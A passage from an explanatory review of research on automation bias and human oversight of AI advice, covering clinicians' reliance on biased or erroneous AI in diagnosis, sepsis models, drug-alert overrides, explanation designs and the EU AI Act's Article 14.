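The experts' scepticism could help patients by stopping a psychologist from dropping a correct diagnosis because of bad advice, but it could also harm them by stopping a psychologist from correcting a wrong one. Finding out which happens more often requires cases with known answers, including some where only the psychologist is right and some where only the AI is. The study also concerned output agreement, not cue agreement.

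### When the AI uses the wrong findings

If cue agreement helps people catch errors, doctors should be good at rejecting advice from an AI that visibly relies on something irrelevant. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians (summarized in Patient Safety Learning, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2023). According to The Hospitalist, participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

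Each participant saw predictions from a normal AI for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. One biased AI, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. Some participants also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased AIs, these parts were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave participants who noticed a good reason to disregard the AI.

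Participants were right 73% of the time without AI. Normal AI predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heat maps. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with heat maps. That 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the heat maps gave no detectable protection against biased predictions.

This is evidence that a mismatch in cues is not enough to make a doctor wary. In the airliner example, a pilot could see immediately that a neighbour was still in its lane. A heat map is harder to interpret, because the doctor has to work out what a bright patch means and then decide whether it is a reason for the diagnosis. The study did not compare the biased AI with an equally wrong AI that relied on sensible findings, so doctors may still have been somewhat more resistant than they would have been to a more plausible mistake.

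Wrong suggestions can influence doctors even when the AI shows no findings. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct rating.

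| Radiologists' experience | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with unaided reading, so they do not isolate the harm done by the wrong suggestions. The correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the first column, while the wrong ones lowered those in the second. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also points out that the AI was simulated, so its errors may not resemble those of a system in use. A real AI may tend to fail on images that radiologists also find hard or on ones they find easy, and the experiments on human-like errors suggest that the difference affects how many people follow it.

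AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers assessed the same 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with prompts from a commercial AI system. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The readers apparently took the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong.

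Their eyes rested on these mammograms less often and for less time than before, but both measures fell by only about 4% to 6%. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the loss of almost half of the detections, so readers may also have dismissed signs that they saw.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the AI had marked as suspicious, the median reader correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the AI. One possible reason is that each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that had already worried them. In one example, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram alone, but only two did when the AI's marks showed scores of 10% and 35%.

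These unaided results also show roughly how much the readers' errors overlapped with the AI's. The median reader was wrong on 79% of the AI's false alarms but on only 29% of the cancers it missed. Much of the value of a second opinion therefore lay in the missed cancers, which human readers could often have caught, but those were also the cases where the AI's failure to flag anything made readers perform worse. The researchers had selected an unusual set of cases, so the overlap in routine screening could be quite different.

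Experience may help most when an AI's mistake is understandable. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI's false alarms included harmless variations in the shape of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. A slight bulge in an artery is a real cue for an aneurysm, and the experienced readers presumably knew when to discount it. Each group had only three readers, though.

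Harmful changes of mind may be much less common outside experiments that plant many errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found such changes, the clearest form of automation bias, in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not detectably change how often they occurred, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

Doctors who change their answer after seeing an AI's advice haven't necessarily deferred to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed their rating of a mammogram gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Some said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, which is a new cue for a doctor to evaluate. Others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, which may have added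 no evidence about the image.

### Language models with planted errors

Unlike most image programs, language models can describe a patient in the doctor's own terms. A model can mention the fever and cough that the doctor noticed and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The doctor and the model may therefore seem to share a judgment policy, whether or not the findings the model mentions determined its answer.

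*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other group's were unaltered.

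Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the harm in those cases was about twice these average differences. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the course had not made them ignore it.

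The model's age matters little to this result. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the researchers inserted these errors themselves, so the trial measured how physicians respond to wrong advice, not how often they would receive it. The trial also did not measure which findings the physicians relied on. Every group, including the control, received AI advice, so the trial can't show how much the correct recommendations helped or whether the flawed set was worse than no advice.

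Physicians in another study resisted wrong advice better. In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. The two studies used different cases and different errors, so one group of physicians may have found the errors easier to recognize. Training in AI also differs from knowledge of the disease in question.

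In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians an AI that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. For each of 16 questions, the physicians first answered without the AI, then saw its answer and sources. They rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. The researchers did not plant the AI's errors.

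Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the cases where following the AI would have corrected or caused a mistake.

| Physician's view of the sources | Changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
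| None supported the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought a source supported the AI were much more likely to adopt its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Reading the sources helped somewhat, since they saw support for 71% of the AI's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the physicians often missed this.

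Chanda and colleagues stress that they did not vary the quality of the sources, and the result for wrong answers rests on only 48 decisions. The causation could also run the other way, since physicians who already found the AI's answer plausible may have been more willing to see support for it in a textbook. In either case, the physicians checked the evidence as careful users should, but the check often failed.

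### Models that learn from clinicians' actions

In all these experiments, the doctor and the AI assessed the same image or description. Risk models in hospitals can also use what the doctor has done. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, provides the clearest example:

1. A doctor notices that a patient looks unwell and suspects sepsis.
2. The doctor orders a blood culture and perhaps antibiotics, and the orders enter the electronic record before any result comes back.
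3. Past patients with such orders had sepsis more often than other patients, so the model has learned to treat the orders as a sign of risk.
4. The patient's score rises, and the doctor receives an alert.

The alert is partly based on the doctor's own suspicion, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears. Suppose doctors order blood cultures for 100 patients, 30 of whom have sepsis. A model that flags everyone with an order will flag all 100, so a flagged patient still has a 30% chance of sepsis. A second model ignores the orders and flags 80% of the patients with sepsis and 20% of the others. It flags 24 patients with sepsis and 14 without, so its alert raises the chance to 63%. A doctor who mistakes the first model for the second will be far too confident that a flagged patient has sepsis.

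The first model also fails when help would be most valuable. If nobody suspects sepsis, nobody orders a culture, so the model has no order to detect and misses the same patient the doctor missed. This is high error overlap without cue agreement in the usual sense, because the model relies on the doctor's orders rather than on the patient findings the doctor uses.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues measured how much a model can learn from such actions in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021). They used administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions, including the charges from the first day. A charge shows that someone ordered a test but not what the test found. Models trained on this information predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used full medical records. The AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random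 patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

This result means that a high AUROC alone is weak evidence that a model has detected anything the clinicians hadn't. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore argue that a model meant to guide individual decisions should do better than one given only the clinicians' actions. The result does not prove that the models with full records relied on those actions, since two models can predict equally well from different information, just as a doctor who uses temperature can match a program that uses a blood test.

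Another test is how well a model predicts before clinicians begin to act. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues examined a widely used model from Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, using data on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when the researchers also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, for example by ordering a blood culture or giving antibiotics.

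The model was therefore no better than chance at ranking who would develop sepsis among patients whom clinicians had not yet recognized. The drop is consistent with the model partly picking up signs of clinicians' suspicions. But patients also tend to get sicker over time, so worsening vital signs, as well as new orders, could have improved the later predictions. Separating the two effects would require comparing the model with and without the orders at the same point in time.

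An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion can still be useful. If a junior doctor is worried about a patient, the alert could bring the case to a specialist's attention. The specialist would still need to know that the alert was based partly on the junior doctor's orders, or one person's suspicion would look like two independent opinions.

### Why clinicians override drug alerts

Drug-safety alerts have almost the opposite problem, because they often don't account for what the clinician knows. Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and needs an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. The prescribing software displays a warning because the two drugs interact. But the doctor has already lowered the warfarin dose and arranged a blood test for later in the week, so the warning adds nothing and the doctor overrides it.

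In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged 29% to 100% of these overrides appropriate. The ranges are wide partly because the studies covered different kinds of alerts.

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018) shows that the share of overrides judged appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Clinicians overrode about 73% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers considered about 60% of overrides appropriate across all the alert types studied. The figure was 98% for duplicate drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 2.2% for alerts that recommended a different drug because of the patient's kidney function.

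Context probably explains much of this contrast. A doctor may prescribe two similar drugs on purpose, such as when moving a patient from one to the other. An allergy entry may record an upset stomach from years ago. The doctor knows something that the alert doesn't take into account. A kidney function alert, however, may use a laboratory value that the doctor has overlooked or given too little weight, in which case the difference in cues is a reason to take the alert seriously.

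Overriding an alert for the wrong reasons can have serious consequences. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong and colleagues (2018) followed 2,448 overrides. Reviewers judged 82% appropriate. There were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers' judgments, though perhaps imperfect, did separate more dangerous overrides from safer ones.

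Designers could reduce unnecessary warnings by having the software account for what the clinician has already done. In the warfarin example, a lower dose and an order for a blood test would be good reasons to suppress the alert. The same kind of data can make a sepsis alert redundant, but it is useful here because the software would treat the order as a sign that the doctor has dealt with the danger, rather than as further evidence of it.

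## Does showing the advisor's cues improve reliance?

A designer can tell operators which cues an advisor uses instead of leaving them to infer the cues from its advice. The results described so far are mixed. Heat maps did not detectably protect doctors from biased AIs, but telling people which cues a sales algorithm used reduced their forecasting error by 25%. The forecasters knew things the algorithm might not, and the list of cues let them check whether it had already used that information. The value of showing an advisor's cues may therefore depend on what the operator can do with the information.

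### Feedback based on the lens model

Outcome feedback gives people the right answer after each case. Cognitive feedback describes the relationships in the lens model: how well each cue indicates the truth, how much weight a judge gives it, and how consistently the judge applies those weights. A doctor who learns that they misjudged ten of their last fifty patients knows that something is wrong, but learning that they give pulse twice as much weight as they should also shows them what to change.

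Researchers first used cognitive feedback to improve people's own judgments. Telling people how the cues relate to the truth helped, but telling them how they weighted the cues had little effect by itself. Seong and Bisantz (2008), in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, used the same approach to describe a decision aid to its users. Participants identified aircraft with help from aids of varying quality, and only some participants received lens-model information about the aid.

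Participants with this information performed better than those without it. They could compensate for a poor aid, and their trust matched the aid's quality more closely. These results are stronger evidence of better reliance than higher accuracy with a good aid, because following every aid more often wouldn't help people compensate for a poor one.

*Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012) describes the method as telling one judge in advance about another's policy and performance. The two kinds of information could help in different ways. Operators who know that an aid gives too much weight to speed can discount its warning about a fast airliner but still take its other warnings seriously. If they know only that the aid is often wrong, they can rely on it less overall but can't tell which warnings to doubt. Comparing people who had both kinds of information with people who had neither doesn't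 show which kind helped.

### Changing the user's own weights

Feedback can also move the user's judgment policy towards the advisor's. Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006), in *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, explain why a designer might want this. Suppose a company chooses which customers to send a catalogue, based on how recently, how often and how much each has bought. A manager who cares most about the amount spent will often disagree with a model that gives more weight to recent purchases, and may rate the model poorly even if following it would earn more money.

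The experiment in *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in DSS Affects DSS Evaluations* (2009) tested giving users of a decision support system feedback on how much better they could do and feedback on how to correct their decisions. Either kind alone had little effect on users' decision policies, but the two together brought those policies closer to the system's. Users whose policies had moved closer also rated the system more favourably.

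Kayande and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Knowing how much they could gain motivates people to try harder but doesn't show them what to do differently. Corrections do, but people can follow them without learning the reasons, and then go back to their old habits when the corrections stop.

This approach deliberately increases cue agreement. It assumes that the system's model is close to the truth, so users who move towards the model also move towards the truth. If the model gives too much weight to recent purchases, users will learn the same mistake from the feedback. Error overlap will then increase, and higher ratings for the system would not reveal the problem.

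### Getting people to consult the advisor

Some people never look at the advice. Sieck and Arkes (2005) recount in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* that emergency doctors used an accurate formula for diagnosing heart disease on only 2.8% of patients once its use became optional. Sieck and Arkes tested whether overconfidence causes such neglect by asking people to judge whether prospective jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. Participants saw five cues about each juror, such as age and attendance at religious services, and could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction.

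The equation was right on 77% of the cases used to build it and 74% of new ones. In the first experiment, with 114 students, those with access to the equation consulted it for only 30% to 43% of the jurors, depending on whether they had received outcome feedback (the right answer after each of the first 120 jurors). They were right 65% of the time, compared with about 61% for students without access. The feedback did not make students less overconfident about the next 60 jurors.

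A second experiment, with 148 people, tested two other methods. Showing people a graph of their confidence and accuracy had no detectable effect. Periodically asking them whether they had been right at least half the time when their answers differed from the equation's made them consult it more often, but their share of correct answers barely changed.

In the third experiment, 75 students judged 60 jurors before the equation became available. Some then saw how far their confidence exceeded their accuracy, and had to answer questions about the gap from memory. This group later consulted the equation for 68% of jurors, compared with 48% in the control group. They matched its answer 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the control group, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 64%.

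The gain apparently came from following the equation more often, not from recognizing when it was wrong. When students gave a different answer from the equation, they were right only about 20% of the time with the feedback and 25% without it. The equation was wrong on 26% of cases, so departing from it at random would have worked about as well. The feedback corrected students' opinion of their own ability, which was useful because the equation was better than they were, but it gave them no information about the equation's cues.

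### What explanations add on average

Recent research on showing an advisor's cues mostly concerns explanations of AI advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between possible answers. AI advice with explanations raised accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. But the explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations over AI advice alone, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants.

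In the experiment on used-car prices by Mishra and colleagues, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be about one point. Even that may be too high, because the average effect was 0.28 in the studies Haag judged to have a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the 0.05 could be due to chance. The effect did not differ significantly between explanations that listed the features that had mattered, those that showed similar cases, and those that described what would have changed the AI's answer.

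Haag's analysis measured accuracy, not how well people told good advice from bad. A small average effect can also hide opposing effects. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and measured how often they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with more mistakes. The experiment varied only the explanations, so it can't establish that seeing the AI as competent or responsible caused the mistakes.

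Some explanations have helped much more. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts' median error rate in a manufacturing task was about five times lower with heat maps than with the AI's prediction alone. Experts who know what a faulty part looks like may be able to check the AI's answer by glancing at the marked area, whereas a heat map on an X-ray takes more interpretation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research that fits this account. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

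### When the advisor's evidence seems to agree

The car-price experiment also tested what people do when they can see whether different parts of the AI's evidence agree. Mishra and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, assess each price from the photographs, from the technical details, and from both together, and used the combined assessment as the advice. Of four groups of 60 people, one saw only the advice, one saw the advice and the two separate verdicts, one saw the advice with an explanation, and one saw the advice and both verdicts, each with an explanation.

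Each participant judged 16 cars whose prices three car experts had already assessed. The photo-based and detail-based verdicts agreed on half of the cars and conflicted on the other half. The researchers selected the cars so that the advice was right for 75% of the cars in each half. Whether the verdicts agreed was therefore no indication of whether the advice was right. The table combines the groups with and without explanations.

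| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts agreed:** right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| **Verdicts agreed:** wrong advice rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Verdicts conflicted:** right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| **Verdicts conflicted:** wrong advice rejected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy on those cars rose by 3.8 percentage points. Seeing that the verdicts conflicted made almost no difference.

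Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't have learned that agreement was uninformative. Agreement is often good evidence when two judges make independent errors, as in the infection example. But these verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake about a car whether it used the photographs or the technical details.

Even a participant who had good reason to be more confident in the advice after agreement should have been less confident in it after conflict. Suppose a participant thought the advice was right 75% of the time overall but 85% of the time when the verdicts agreed. The verdicts agreed on half of the cars, so the advice could be right on only 65% of the others.

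Participants may have ignored conflict between the verdicts because nothing told them what it meant. The explanations did not resolve it, since each supported its own verdict. The photo-based verdict also tended to be that the price was reasonable, so participants may have discounted its disagreement with the technical details. Or they may not have looked at the separate verdicts; the researchers did not record whether they did.

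Explanations improved accuracy by about three percentage points. People followed correct advice more often with explanations (74.6%) than without them (69.9%), and rejected wrong advice about as often (37.7% with, 40.0% without). The increase in following did not differ detectably between correct and wrong advice, so explanations may have made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI rather than better at judging its advice.

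### Which cues, and how good they are

Unlike the car-price display, the information in Seong and Bisantz's experiment included how well the advisor's judgments reflected the truth. Suppose a program flags a patient for infection and shows that a fast pulse was the main reason. The doctor knows which cue the program used, but not whether that cue was a good reason for the alert. If the doctor also knows that the program gives pulse too much weight, they can discount the alert when nothing else is abnormal. They may also be able to check the cue, for example by taking the pulse again or asking whether the patient has just climbed the stairs.

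Mishra and colleagues make a similar point about their own display, which described how the AI reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. They also cite a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues, in which seeing an AI's intermediate conclusions made people agree with it more without making them more accurate. People's agreement with the AI reflected its performance only when they could correct those conclusions.

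People can also learn through practice how good an advisor's cues are. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. With explanations but no outcome feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the margin of error included zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

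The evidence for this is tentative. Only ten of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so studies with feedback may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the results. People also learn less from feedback when cues predict outcomes poorly. The jurors' characteristics were only moderately informative, so whether an answer was right did not reliably show how well a student had judged. That may be one reason why seeing 120 right answers helped the students in Sieck and Arkes's first experiment so little. The students also saw the equation's answers but not its weights, so they had little chance to learn which kinds of juror it predicted wrongly.

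Validity information, easy checking and practice could together explain why showing an advisor's cues works in some studies and not in others. But the studies also used different kinds of advisor and different tasks, such as identifying aircraft and pricing used cars, which may also explain the mixed results. The cockpit experiments are also inconclusive, because seeing an alert's criterion changed when people reacted but did not clearly help them tell real collision courses from harmless ones.

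### Discussing the cues one at a time

Operators can also give their opinion on each cue before discussing the overall answer. Mishra and colleagues describe a study in which people gave opinions on the separate dimensions of a decision, then discussed with the AI the dimensions where they and the AI differed. This improved appropriate reliance compared with a conventional AI explanation.

Suppose a doctor and a program both conclude that a feverish patient has no infection. A display of their answers would show only that they agree. When asked about each cue, the doctor says that the temperature suggests infection, that the slow pulse means nothing because the patient takes a beta-blocker, and that a normal blood test decided the matter. The program has no record of the drug, so it counts the slow pulse as evidence against infection. Comparing how they used each cue reveals that the program's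 answer rests partly on a mistake, so it supports the doctor's conclusion less than it seemed to.

Discussing only the cues on which the operator and advisor differ works best against errors that one of them makes alone. If both rely on the same faulty thermometer, for example, both will treat the temperature as evidence of infection, and there will be no difference to discuss. To catch a shared error, the system would also have to ask about cues on which they agree, which would take more of the operator's time.

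### Making people think before they accept advice

Other designs, called cognitive forcing, try to make people think harder about the case without necessarily telling them anything new about the advisor. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. One version showed the AI's suggestion only if the participant asked for it, another showed it after the participant had answered, and the third made everyone wait 30 seconds to see it.

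Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the method may be less effective for people who are less inclined to check.

Showing the advisor's cues doesn't always improve reliance. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes one in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it.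 Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the advice badly.

Reducing over-reliance can make decisions worse if people also reject more correct advice. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the AI is right 75% of the time, and a forcing design makes people follow both correct and incorrect advice ten percentage points less often. Per 100 cases, they lose 7.5 correct answers by rejecting correct advice and gain 2.5 by rejecting incorrect advice, so accuracy falls by five percentage points.

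One way to limit this drawback is to slow people down only when they seem likely to accept advice too readily. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), making people consider the AI's advice closely when their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, delaying the advice for ten seconds with a message that the AI was thinking did not reduce under-reliance.

A conflict within the advisor's own evidence might show which piece of advice is wrong, whereas a person's level of trust doesn't. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the advice's reliability. This would avoid the false reassurance that participants got from seeing agreement. But conflict is a useful warning only if it predicts the AI's errors, and it did not for the cars in their experiment.

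## What follows for human oversight of high-stakes AI?

An overseer can correct an AI's mistake only if something they see or know reveals it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as designated people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. In their account, catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work.

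An overseer who weighs cues the way the AI does can easily follow its reasoning, but won't notice anything wrong when the cues they share mislead them both. An overseer who uses different cues may notice that error, but may also reject good advice because it doesn't fit those cues.

Suppose a hospital can choose between two overseers for a program that diagnoses infections. One uses the same cues as the program and rejects 10% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. The other uses different cues and rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer corrects an error and rejecting a right one causes an error. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients.

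| Program's errors | Overseer with the same cues | Overseer with different cues |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 corrected, 16 caused | 120 corrected, 80 caused |
| 50 | 5 corrected, 19 caused | 30 corrected, 95 caused |

The overseer with different cues helps far more when the program is often wrong, but does far more harm when the program is usually right. The hospital could limit that harm by sending rejected answers to a second doctor instead of reversing them. With the more accurate program, the overseer with different cues would send that doctor 125 cases, and the program would be wrong in 30 of them. Whether the second review is worth the time depends partly on how much worse it is to miss an infection than to treat a healthy patient.

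These rejection rates are invented, and experiments support only parts of the argument. In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants accepted more advice that contradicted their own answers, whether right or wrong, from aids that made human-like errors than from aids that failed on easy questions. This fits both sides of the conflict, but the experiment varied which questions the aids got wrong, not which cues they used. Lu and Yin showed that people who never learn how accurate a model is rely on it more if it has agreed with them. We are still inferring that overseers who use different cues from the AI would catch more of its errors.

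### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies;
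- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Article 14 does not mention cue agreement. But an overseer can hardly understand a diagnostic program's limitations without knowing, for example, that it has no record of the drugs a patient takes.

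Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. In Skitka's flight task, teaching people about the errors that automation encourages reduced commission errors by about a third but did not reduce omission errors. Awareness also doesn't help a doctor who checks every alert against the same faulty thermometer that the program uses.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The rule doesn't require them to use different evidence, so both could compare the same blurred photograph and easily make the same mistake.

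As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them after delays in preparing the technical standards. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

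Systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older, unchanged diagnostic program without Article 14 ever applying to it. Aviation has its own safety law, and regulators must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components under that law.

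Once the duties apply, someone will have to check whether providers meet them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily do this. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether overseers press it at the right moment requires an experiment with people.

### Do overseers correct the AI's errors?

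In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some worked alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

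The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They tended to favour women without AI, showed no such tendency with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. Their oversight therefore did not cancel out the AI's bias, although they did not follow the AI blindly. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

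Participants' pay depended on how the chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. The generic AI's advice was therefore useful for increasing their pay, even though it was a poor guide to fairness. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, and better error detection would not have changed that priority.

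The study also measured something close to cue agreement. Participants stated how much each characteristic mattered to them, then saw the AI's preferences in the same format. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched theirs. But participants' own preferences affected their choices just as much when they had no AI. Someone who prefers male applicants will often pick the man the AI recommends even if they ignore the AI, so the match may have produced output agreement without increasing reliance.

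Studies that record people's judgments before they see the advice avoid this problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. They switched to the AI's opposing answer in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The physicians who used a language model with cited sources did better overall, but they kept their answer only 65% of the time when they had been right and the model was wrong.

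Other results are also mixed. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, which calls for the AI Act to mandate oversight tests, reports that child welfare experts in the United Kingdom corrected incorrect algorithmic advice. In an experiment by the same writers, however, people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

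*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of the empirical evidence comes from controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Errors are usually more common in these studies than at work, and participants have little else to do, so the exact rates may not carry over to a hospital or a bank.

### Giving the overseer separate evidence

The most direct way to reveal shared errors is to give the overseer evidence that the AI doesn't use. Sometimes a separate measurement of the same cue, such as from a second thermometer, is enough. But that won't help if temperature itself is misleading, for instance because the patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. The doctor then needs a different cue, such as a blood test.

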